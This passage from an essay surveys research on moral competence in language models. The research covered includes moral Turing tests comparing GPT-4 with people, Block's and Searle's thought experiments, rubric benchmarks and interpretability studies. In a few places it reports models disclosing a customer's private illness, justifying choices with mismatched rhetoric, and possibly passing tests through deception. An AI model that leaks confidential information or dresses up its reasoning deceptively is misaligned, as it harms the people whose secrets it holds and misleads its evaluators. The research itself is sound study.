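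Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. The reversed description is hardly longer than the original, since it only adds two minus signs. And one of the simplest descriptions of anybody is that he values exactly what he does and does it perfectly. A reasonable description is much more complicated, because it has to include all the ways people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is not proven, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable description. If they are right, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions.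 They see this as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

A model trained to imitate people doesn't have to separate their values from their mistakes, because it copies both, including the doctor's care and her two-line messages. It has to separate them once someone wants it to act as people think they should act instead of as they do.

Human writing doesn't solve this by itself, even though people constantly say which of their actions were mistakes. The man who gossips might say, "I was drunk and I should never have told him." But his apology is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and he might have enjoyed telling the secret and be apologising to protect his reputation. When we believe him, we rely on an assumption, such as that people's sober second thoughts usually reveal what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree in their judgments of each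 other's values and irrationality, and infer that people must share assumptions of this kind. They hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, would be sufficient.

A language model can learn from text that people make these assumptions, and it may predict very accurately which actions they would call lapses. The prediction objective does not favour the conduct that people endorse over the lapses, because the model has to forecast both. In *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether goodness is a natural concept, a participant called Davidad proposes that at some point between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models grasped what it is to be good "rather than merely mirroring human values". If he is right, something besides the record of human behaviour probably helped them. An obvious candidate is post-training, in which developers treat some human behaviour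 as an example to follow and the rest as a mistake.

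## Moral Turing tests and what passing them shows

In post-training, people judge which of a model's answers are good. Researchers can use the same kind of judgment to test the finished model by asking people to compare its moral answers with a person's.

### Indistinguishable, or better

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which restricts Turing's game to conversations about morality. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at identifying it. The test is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand which ethical theory is correct, so a Kantian and a utilitarian can both act as interrogators.

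They saw that this version depends heavily on talk, although plenty of decent people explain themselves badly. They therefore considered showing judges descriptions of what a person and a machine had done, with identifying details removed. But a machine might then fail the test because it stood out by consistently behaving better than people. Their solution was the comparative moral Turing test, in which judges say which of the two is less moral. The machine passes if they don't choose it more often than they choose the person.

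They also noticed a weakness in the comparative test. A machine could occasionally do something appalling and still pass, provided it did slightly better than people the rest of the time. The test could require that the machine never do worse than a person in any comparison, but the standard would still be ordinary human conduct, and people may reasonably want more than that from a machine.

### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

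Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, knew of no earlier systematic trial of either version. They used short descriptions of five moral misdeeds, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five conventional ones, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and trained raters chose the best explanations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered the same questions. The researchers kept its first answers but limited their length, because it had originally written much more than the students. They also deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all its answers.

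The final sample was 286 American adults. They first compared the ten pairs of answers without being told that a machine had written any of them, and only seven people guessed it. For each pair, they said which answer they agreed with more, which author seemed more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, and which seemed the better person. They favored GPT-4 on all of these measures, and there was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test.

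GPT-4's lead was smaller than this list may suggest. Participants could state no preference, and the score for each quality was the number of pairs in which they favoured the student minus the number in which they favoured GPT-4. The average was −2.96 on intelligence, so GPT-4 won about three more pairs out of ten than the students, and −1.17 on virtue, a lead of about one pair. The students were also beginners writing a few sentences for a survey.

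The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right 58 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and 80 per cent of them were right about more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, in which it had to pass for a person.

### Was the machine too good to hide?

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, a difficulty that Allen, Varner and Zinser foresaw, but their results only weakly support this. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for the moral misdeeds than for the conventional ones, yet recognised it slightly less often for the moral ones (about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 73). If quality had been the main clue, they should have recognised it more often there. Ten pairs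 of answers are too few to settle the matter, but there were also more obvious clues. GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer on average, and 70 per cent of participants mentioned length as a difference. The same proportion mentioned word choice, and 48 per cent mentioned how rational the explanation was.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, altered such clues to see whether people relied on them. They collected answers to 60 scenarios, including trolley problems, from 30 people and two OpenAI models older than GPT-4. New participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct guess, identified the source 64 per cent of the time with one model and 71 per cent with its successor. The researchers then had another model shorten the first model's answers and add typing errors like those in the human answers. Detection fell substantially but stayed above chance, so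 people had apparently been recognising the machine partly by its neat typing.

Participants also agreed more with answers they believed a person had written, whether or not one had. They may have marked answers down when they suspected a machine had written them, or they may have assumed that a person had written the answers they liked. Either way, they didn't take good moral reasoning as a sign that a machine had written an answer.

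Style may also have raised the ratings, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published response to the GPT-4 experiment, argues. The evidence from Garcia and colleagues is mixed. Length and typing errors did not by themselves predict whether people agreed with an answer. But in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, participants leaned towards the models' answers before the rewriting and were neutral after it. Style is also hard to separate completely from substance, because choosing the right word for what someone did is part of judging it well.

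### GPT-4 against the ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test than comparison with first-year students. It compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

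GPT-4o may have seen some of these columns in training. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out this risk and avoid it by using the earlier GPT-4 and twenty dilemmas published after its release. They also showed the model one of Appiah's replies so it could match his style. In a pilot study with 187 people, participants who rated single pieces of advice found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who had to choose between the two preferred GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. A small panel of clergy and academics chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but with so few experts this could easily be chance.

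The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, with a choice of whom to ask | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from the first row to the second is hard to interpret because the question also changed, from whom the first group would rather ask to which advice the second group found more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so their difference of about seven points comes from knowing the source.

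This suggests that GPT-4's advice is about as useful as a good columnist's, a more modest conclusion than the earlier study's. Advice can also be useful without being morally sound. On four of the twenty dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice than others had chosen it in advance. In those cases, including one about unattended beach gear, Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. A reader with a practical problem may reasonably prefer a plain instruction, even though it can be wrong.

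Judges also form an impression of the adviser. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, mostly university students in Malaysia. Participants imagined asking a chatbot about dilemmas in areas such as relationships, religion and abortion, then rated such chatbots. Those who found the chatbots more lifelike tended to credit them with more agency, meaning intentions and decisions of their own, and those who saw more agency tended to think them better able to tell right from wrong. Participants who found the chatbots more likeable also tended to rate them higher on telling right from wrong, but didn't credit them with more agency. These associations were fairly weak, the survey can't show causation, and participants didn't read any actual advice. Still, the results are a reason to suspect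 that a pleasant manner leads human judges to rate a machine's moral judgment more highly.

### The same answers from something else

Better experiments could remove many of these distractions. Two thought experiments are meant to show that even a flawless pass would not be enough.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time the judge types something, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It would pass Turing's test and, by the same method, a moral one, where it might give a moving answer about whether to forgive a dying father. Block credited the machine with no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the thought in its answers would be the programmers'.

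Nobody could build Block's table of replies. With 30 keys there are 30^2000, or roughly 10^2954, ways to type 2,000 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of those strings are nonsense, but the sensible ones would still be far too many to store. Block knew this, and his point was that intelligence can't be the same thing as the ability to give sensible answers. But the table's size matters a great deal when we judge real machines, because a machine that does well in a long conversation about anything the judge likes can't be looking up its replies and must be working them out somehow.

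This defence doesn't apply to the experiment with GPT-4, because the judges asked no questions. They read ten prepared answers, which a ten-line table could have supplied. GPT-4 is not such a table, since it can answer questions that nobody has asked before. But a system could do much more than look up answers and still not understand the case. For instance, it could recognise a familiar type of problem and supply the considerations that people usually mention.

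John Searle's Chinese room argument, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is meant to apply to any program, however it works. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers that read like a native speaker's. He understands none of it. If a woman asked about forgiving her dying father, he might give her a wise and gentle reply without knowing that anyone was dying. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding.

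A common objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. His critics answer that the man would then be running a second system that understands what he doesn't. The two sides disagree about what understanding is, and no transcript of the conversation could settle that question.

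Moral competence requires only that the right considerations produce the answer, which may be less than Searle wanted. Suppose the rulebook makes the reply to the woman depend on whether her father is sorry and whether he is still a danger to her. Those facts then help determine the advice, even if nothing in the room understands them. A critic can say that only the marks on the paper affect the reply, so the argument isn't over. But Block and Searle agree that one has to know how the answers are produced, and a moral Turing test is designed to hide this from the judges.

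Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object that a machine could pass a test based on imitation through deception or poor reasoning. They propose verification as a better standard. Designers would build the system so that others can inspect its decisions, and the system would explicitly represent the norms behind them. An inspector could then check whether the refrigerator company's agent had marked the illness as confidential and applied a norm against passing it on.

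This is clearly better than asking a panel for its impressions when the machine has a few well-defined duties. It is much harder to apply to a language model, which contains no list of norms to read, and adding one would raise McDowell's objection to rulebooks again.

### Judging people by what they do

A natural reply is that people judge each other by conduct, and nobody inspects a colleague's brain before trusting her with a secret. Turing remarked that people observe a "polite convention that everyone thinks". The moral Turing test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*. It can look like prejudice to accept good answers as evidence of moral understanding from a person but not from a machine.

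One reason for treating them differently is that the model has read the answers. How much a good answer tells us depends on how likely it would have been anyway:

odds of competence after the answer = odds before × P(good answer, if competent) / P(good answer, if not)

A good answer to a moral question is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a child. If a child who understands why she shouldn't read her friend's diary gives a good reason 80 per cent of the time, and one who doesn't understand gives one 10 per cent of the time, a good reason multiplies the odds that she understands by eight. A model trained on thousands of discussions of the question might give a good reason 95 per cent of the time if competent and 90 per cent if not, which multiplies the odds by less than 1.06. These figures are invented, but the problem affects real tests. The scenarios used by Aharoni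 and colleagues and by Garcia and colleagues come from earlier psychological research. The later newspaper dilemmas were new to GPT-4, but its training data already covered infidelity, one of their subjects.

This objection also applies to a student who memorises model answers for an ethics exam, but the other applies only to machines. When a woman says she is ashamed of having betrayed a friend, her listeners know roughly how people come to say such things. They have bodies and childhoods like hers, they learned the word "ashamed" in similar situations, and they assume that similar causes were at work in her. A model produces the sentence because training adjusted it to predict and then to write sentences of this kind. It may have acquired some understanding along the way, but the sentence is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from her. The same answers would be much more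 impressive from visitors from another planet who had never read human writing.

Even among people, good answers to moral questions are not enough to establish good character. Aharoni and colleagues note that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. This is why people watch how others behave over years, especially when doing right requires sacrifice or nobody is looking. A test that takes one answer per question captures almost none of this behaviour. Oh and Demberg report in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that just relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's verdict, and such a test would miss that instability too.

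### The customer's illness before a panel

A panel could compare the refrigerator company's agent with a human employee by asking both whether it is all right to tell one customer about another's illness. The judges would learn whether the agent can state the norm. Every experiment described above tested something close to this ability, because participants compared answers to questions that already presented a problem to judge.

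To find out whether the agent notices the norm unprompted, the organisers would have to give it and the employee the whole email thread, then show the judges the thread and both replies to the man. Judges who hadn't seen the thread might prefer a reply that reveals the secret, because it explains the delay more fully and sounds more candid. If the agent mentions the illness, it has either missed the norm or ignored it. If it leaves the illness out, it may have noticed the norm, or it may never have used that part of the thread.

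The organisers could also have the man threaten to cancel his order unless he hears the real reason, which would test whether the agent keeps the secret even when doing so interferes with its task. Comparing the agent with a person weakens this test, because if the employee reveals the secret half the time, the agent can do the same and still pass.

The panel cannot tell whether the agent keeps quiet for the sick woman's sake, because two identical notes to the man deserve identical marks whatever produced them. The judges could learn more by changing the case, for example by having the woman herself ask what the company knows about her health. But then they would be testing for competence, and it would no longer matter whether they could tell the agent from the employee.

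## Whether models respond to moral reasons or reproduce moral talk

A good answer to a moral question is weak evidence of competence when the model was trained on thousands of good answers. Testing whether a model grasps the reasons behind its answer first requires an account of what grasping them involves.

### Understanding why something is wrong

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is. Suppose a trustworthy colleague tells a new employee of the refrigerator company that it would be wrong to mention the sick customer's illness to the man waiting for his order. The employee now knows that it would be wrong. But if that is all she knows, she won't know what to do when the next email is slightly different. On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can, at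 least to some degree:

- follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain this in her own words
- conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong
- draw the right conclusion from similar reasons in a similar case
- pick out the right reasons when told that the act is wrong
- pick out the right reasons in a similar case

An employee with these abilities would also keep quiet about a customer's divorce. She would see nothing wrong with telling the delivery driver that the customer needs the refrigerator by Friday, as long as she didn't say why.

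Hills defines understanding by a list of abilities that doesn't mention consciousness or feeling, so her account doesn't exclude machines in advance. Other philosophers, including Paulina Sliwa, think that understanding why an act is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong. The dispute makes little difference to testing, because we would also expect someone who knew the reasons to use them in a new case.

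A blackmailer may have every ability on the list, so understanding in this sense does not guarantee acting well. A language model's explanations are the weakest evidence that it understands, because it has read many explanations and may be repeating them. Its responses to new cases are better evidence, provided the cases really are new.

### Three obstacles to a test

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) set out the testing plan that May helped to write. They want evidence of competence because nobody can check a model's verdict on every case it will be given. A hospital that used a model to help allocate organs for transplant, for example, would need some reason to expect good judgment about patients unlike those in the test.

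The facsimile problem is the first of three obstacles that Haas and colleagues describe. To get round it, they propose cases that are unlikely to be in the training text and that are designed to mislead a system that guesses what people want to hear. In one example, a man becomes the father of a child conceived by artificial insemination with his own father's sperm, which makes him the child's half-brother. A model that goes by resemblance might condemn this as incest, although no relatives have slept together. A model that understands why incest is wrong would recognise that much of what makes it wrong is absent here, and might raise other concerns, such as what to tell the child.

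Such a case is useful because it combines familiar considerations in an unfamiliar way. It becomes less useful over time because later models can be trained on the paper and what people write about it.

The second obstacle, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations can bear on a single case, alongside details that don't matter. Haas and colleagues want evaluators to vary relevant and irrelevant details separately, as in May's surprise party example. In the email case, a relevant change would be making the man the sick woman's husband, whom she has asked to handle the delivery, and an irrelevant one would be having him write on a Tuesday.

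Both kinds of change are necessary, because only a model that changes its answer for the husband and not for the day of the week behaves as if it had grasped what matters. A model that always refuses to discuss customers' health would give the same answer on any day, but it would also refuse to talk to the husband. A model that answered at random would often change its answer for the husband, but it would also often change its answer when only the day was different.

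Haas and colleagues call the third obstacle the problem of pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, so an answer that is wrong in one may be right in another. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that a global initiative to develop evaluations for particular cultures may be needed. Snoswell and colleagues similarly complain that most existing tests compare models with a "ground truth" even though reasonable people disagree about the answers.

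Models seem to have trouble representing moral disagreement. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. The models' judgments matched people's where most people agreed. Where people were divided, the models did not reflect the range of opinion, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. A low temperature setting would also narrow the range of a model's answers.

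This is not clearly a failure of understanding, since no single person's opinion reflects the range of opinion either, and we don't fault people for that. It matters more in a model because millions of people may consult the same one. A prompt encouraging the models to consider more values substantially narrowed the gap, so they apparently could use those values but didn't unless prompted.

### When nobody marks the facts that matter

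Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can pick out the morally relevant facts for themselves. They point out that writers of test scenarios usually make these facts easy to find. Writers leave out irrelevant details, choose verbs such as "steal" and "save" that show what is at stake, and end with a choice that makes the dilemma obvious. Readers also expect a short story to mention only what is relevant, so any detail that remains looks important.

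Their first experiment used twelve vignettes of this kind from published collections. Six models answered five questions about each: which features matter morally, how much each matters, why, what to conclude overall, and what else they would need to know. People without philosophical training answered the same questions. The researchers collected four to six human answers per vignette and kept the best, but used each model's first answer. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

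The researchers analysed these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning contests between pairs into a ranking. It gives each competitor a strength, β. With the human answers fixed at zero, the probability that a rater prefers a model's answer to the human one is:

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o's strength at identifying the features that matter was 0.33, which means raters would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five questions.

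The second experiment used twelve scenarios from an unpublished database. The researchers had the moral vocabulary removed and the relevant facts surrounded with irrelevant ones. They also added answers by professional philosophers and recruited 586 new raters. These are the results for identifying the features that matter, with the strengths converted to probabilities:

| Source of the answer | Preferred to the human answer: published vignettes | Preferred to the human answer: new scenarios |
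|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| OpenAI's o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Philosophers | not included | no clear difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also significantly worse than people at weighting the features. The models were weak mainly at identifying what mattered. No model was clearly worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than people at recognising what further information would help.

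This result is less decisive than it looks. The new scenarios differed from the old ones in at least three ways: they were unpublished, contained more irrelevant detail and no longer used moral vocabulary. The experiment can't show which change made the models do worse. GPT-4o also helped rewrite the scenarios, which may have made them easier for GPT-4o. The philosophers' answers were rated no higher than the lay answers, even though the researchers chose the best of three for each scenario. Philosophers may be no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, or lay raters may not recognise a better analysis, in which case their ratings are also a poor guide to the models.

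The six models are also old, but the same weakness appeared in the much newer models that Goel and Gurevych tested on errands. Those models disclosed less when they had to list the relevant norms before writing. In both experiments, the models were better at handling moral considerations than at noticing them without help.

### Changing verdicts, fixed phrases

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reported that relabelling the answer options can reverse a model's verdict. Somebody who understood why an act was wrong wouldn't change her mind for that reason. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. An experiment by Shaw and colleagues found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than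 30 per cent, even when the case was fairly clear.

People's moral judgments are unstable too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. Nobody concluded that the philosophers had no moral understanding. But reading one dilemma can draw attention to a moral consideration that also applies to the next, which a label such as "(A)" can't do. When changing the labels changes a model's verdict, at least part of that verdict comes from habits about test formats. The rest may still depend on the case, so a useful experiment would compare the effect of changing the morally relevant facts with the effect of changing the labels.

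Early models also judged particular cases in ways that didn't fit the general values they stated. José Luiz Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about which values are relevant to right and wrong, then short scenes in which someone violates one of these values. Each model's answers were reasonably consistent within each test, but not between the two. Nunes and colleagues called this hypocrisy, a word that suggests concealing one's real values. A simpler explanation is that a questionnaire about values and a story about a cruel remark resemble different kinds of human writing. A system that continued each in the usual way could easily contradict itself without concealing anything.

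*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* looked for a similar mismatch within single answers. It used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment (stage 1) through respect for law and order (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). Thirteen models answered six well-known dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers asked for an ordinary answer, step-by-step reasoning, and an answer in the role of a moral philosopher. Other models assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses, placing 86 per cent at stages 5 and 6, where only about 20 per cent of people belong, and 10 per cent at stage 4, the most common stage for adults.

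In most models, the stage of the justification matched the stage of the choice fairly well, with an overall association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave a high-stage justification for a choice that fitted a lower stage. The researchers propose that models learn the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning from training that rewards it, and call this "moral ventriloquism".

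That is a plausible explanation of the high stages. Raters probably like to read about dignity and universal rights, and textbooks discuss Heinz at length. The evidence of a mismatch is weaker. Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and at most stages one can argue for either choice. Someone at stage 4 might let Heinz steal because he vowed to care for his wife, or forbid it because society depends on people obeying the law. It is therefore doubtful that a choice without its reasons has a stage, and the scoring here relied on models' opinions about which choice matched which stage.

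Models scored at nearly the same stage on every dilemma, from 5.28 on average for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and the researchers also treat this as a sign of empty rhetoric. But a stage describes only the type of principle an answer appeals to, so two quite different arguments can get the same score. A model could appeal to the wife's right to life in one case and to a patient's right to the truth in another.

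### Giving the models the philosophers' task

Scoring a model's reasoning instead of its verdict may be a fairer test. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 moral cases with scoring guides written by experts. Each case in the public half has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted by importance. One criterion might be whether the answer identifies everyone the decision affects. A language model judges whether another model's analysis meets each criterion. The leading models met only about 60 to 75 per cent of the criteria.

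Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this comparison is unfair. The philosophers' task was to list everything a good analysis might include, while the models' task was to write an analysis. A good essay on a dilemma doesn't mention every consideration, because it follows a line of argument. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases, using the instructions the philosophers had received, and had the same judging model check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them:

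| Model | Philosophers' points in its rubric | Score for its own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three rows are good evidence that leading models can produce most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant. The other rows make this result harder to interpret. The last four models have between 3 and 8 billion adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, yet Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. But a test on which a very small model does about as well as a leading one may measure something easy. The scores for writing an analysis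 separate the small models from the leading ones much more clearly.

This may be partly because some considerations apply to nearly every dilemma. A list that mentions honesty, consent, the people affected and the long-term consequences will overlap with most rubrics. Researchers could check this by scoring each list against the rubric for a different case. If it still captured 60 per cent of the points, much of the 89 per cent would be weak evidence that the model had understood the particular dilemma.

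Zhu and Lazar also argue that the philosophers' criteria were too strict. Some required two things, such as a solution that was both "suitable and humane". GPT-5.4 classified 44 per cent of the 11,450 criteria as breaking MoReBench's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. It generated new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new wording, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

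Bad wording can lower scores. Zhu and Lazar found that when a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made nearly the same point, answers satisfied the model's version about 4 to 6 percentage points more often. But two of the models being tested had rewritten the test. The new version was also less informative, since Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 per cent on it and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Perhaps the original criteria demanded too much, or perhaps the rewrite dropped some demands that a careful philosopher would make.

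In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 rubric points that only the models made, summed over eleven models, and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. Most of the models' surplus was about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to its conclusion or admitting uncertainty. In the three other main categories (consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles), the models made 1,448 points of their own and the philosophers 1,330. That near parity is still impressive for the models, but it is well short of their lead of more than two to one in the totals. The philosophers mentioned effects on careers and institutions more often, and the models mentioned deception and humiliation more often.

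A model can also list considerations without weighing them. It might respond to the refrigerator company's email by correctly listing the woman's privacy, the man's interest in an honest explanation and the company's reputation. Someone who understands the case sees that the woman's privacy determines what the company may reveal, and that the man's interest in honesty only rules out lying to him. A person could list all three considerations and still tell him about her illness. Zhu and Lazar argue that the rewritten test shows that models can weigh considerations too, but they concede that rubrics can't properly check whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it.

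Nobody gave philosophers the models' original task, and this limitation may make the models look worse than they are. A philosopher's own free analysis might also score around 70 per cent against another philosopher's rubric. RIET Lab tested whether twelve leading models could apply a given moral principle to a case, and similarly attributes a large share of their low scores to the output format and the way the task was framed.

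All these rubric scores depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as the same moral point. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a bootstrapping problem, since a judge has to be morally sensitive to recognise moral sensitivity. Instead of scoring whether each answer is correct, it proposes testing whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter morally. This avoids some of the circularity, but a model that always gave the same generic list would pass, so the test also needs changes that *should* alter the answer.

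Lazar worked on both the sceptical experiment by Kilov and colleagues and the reply to *MoReBench*. The experiment and the reply are compatible, because the scenarios with buried facts gave models less help than a request for a rubric does. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can write excellent rubrics and still fail in a messier setting, and that their results leave open whether it judges for the right sort of reasons.

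### Moral concepts inside the network

An observer can't see a person's reasons, but researchers can examine what a language model computes between the question and the answer. At each word, the model has a long list of numbers called its hidden state, which each layer of the network updates. If a moral concept influences the answer, it should leave some trace in these numbers.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such traces in fourteen models with 7 to 70 billion adjustable numbers. They relied on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for care, they averaged the hidden states for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for a contrasting set:

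v = mean hidden state (care) − mean hidden state (contrast)

The contrasting scenarios involved the other foundations or breaches of ordinary social norms. For any new text with hidden state h, the product v · h, with v scaled to length 1, measures how far h points in the direction of care. Yu and colleagues applied this measure to Reddit posts that people had labelled, without showing the models the labels. The models' distinctions between the foundations matched people's. These distinctions appeared during pretraining, and post-training altered some of them.

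The researchers also added the directions to a model's hidden state as it answered, a method called steering, and its moral answers shifted predictably. They conclude that models don't merely mimic moral language.

A system has to represent the difference between cruelty and disloyalty to predict what people will write about them, so very good mimicry would also produce the internal structure that Yu and colleagues found. Their results count against the cruder suspicion that models only match stock phrases, but they don't show whether a model uses moral considerations to make decisions or only to predict what people will write.

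It is also easy to mistake something else for a moral concept. When a model completes the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component that affects the answer might be responding to the moral content, the request for an evaluation or the word "morally". In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) separated these three in fourteen open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

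They studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one, by a method called activation patching. For one pair of phrases, it works like this:

1. The model reads "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The researchers add up the probabilities it gives to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", and subtract those of 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong".
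2. The model reads the same sentence with "Comforting" in place of "Mocking", and the researchers save what each head produces.
3. They run the "Mocking" sentence again, but replace the output of a single head with the one it produced for "Comforting".
4. The change in the score is that head's effect. Its share is the size of this effect divided by the sum for all the heads.

In each model, the researchers used moral sentences to pick out ten heads that seemed moral, then tested these heads on 227 new pairs of phrases that five people had rated. Some pairs were moral, like the one about the crying child. Others were about prudence, etiquette (such as greeting or avoiding the host when arriving at a party), aesthetics or evidence. A third group, such as harvests after good or bad weather, involved no judgment of anyone's conduct.

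The ten heads showed no sign of being specifically moral, because their share of the effect was about the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. The ratio between the shares was 1.00, with a 97.5 per cent confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word "morally", it was 0.90. Disabling the heads removed 23 per cent of the preference for the better act in moral pairs and 28 per cent in pairs about other norms. On 400 scenarios from an established ethics test, disabling them removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten heads chosen at random.

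The heads weren't limited to norms. When the word "morally" was left out, they contributed just as much to the model's evaluation of winning or losing a village raffle, where nobody's conduct is in question. They seem to help the model evaluate whatever people do or whatever happens to them.

The models could tell the standards apart. When the researchers asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the standard to which the models gave the highest probability matched the human raters' choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But this distinction had little influence on the models' verdicts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from the hidden state, the preference for the better act in moral pairs fell by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models.

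Liga and colleagues found an internal version of the facsimile problem. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many simpler features, and found features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. They were active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" and nearly inactive for a moral phrase without that word. A researcher who had tested only moral sentences ending in "morally" could have wrongly concluded that the features represented a moral concept.

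A model that uses the same heads to judge cruelty and bad manners may still be able to distinguish them. People may also judge both with general abilities, and Railton found little sign of a separate moral organ in the brain. The psychologists who studied children asked a different question, which was whether hitting would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. A model could use the same heads to prefer comforting to mocking and greeting to avoiding, and still answer that question differently for cruelty and for bad manners.

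### What a represented norm proves

Suppose researchers find a direction in the hidden state of the refrigerator company's agent that reliably separates proper from improper disclosures. The agent might still not use this information when it replies. The small models separated the two almost perfectly and disclosed secrets anyway.

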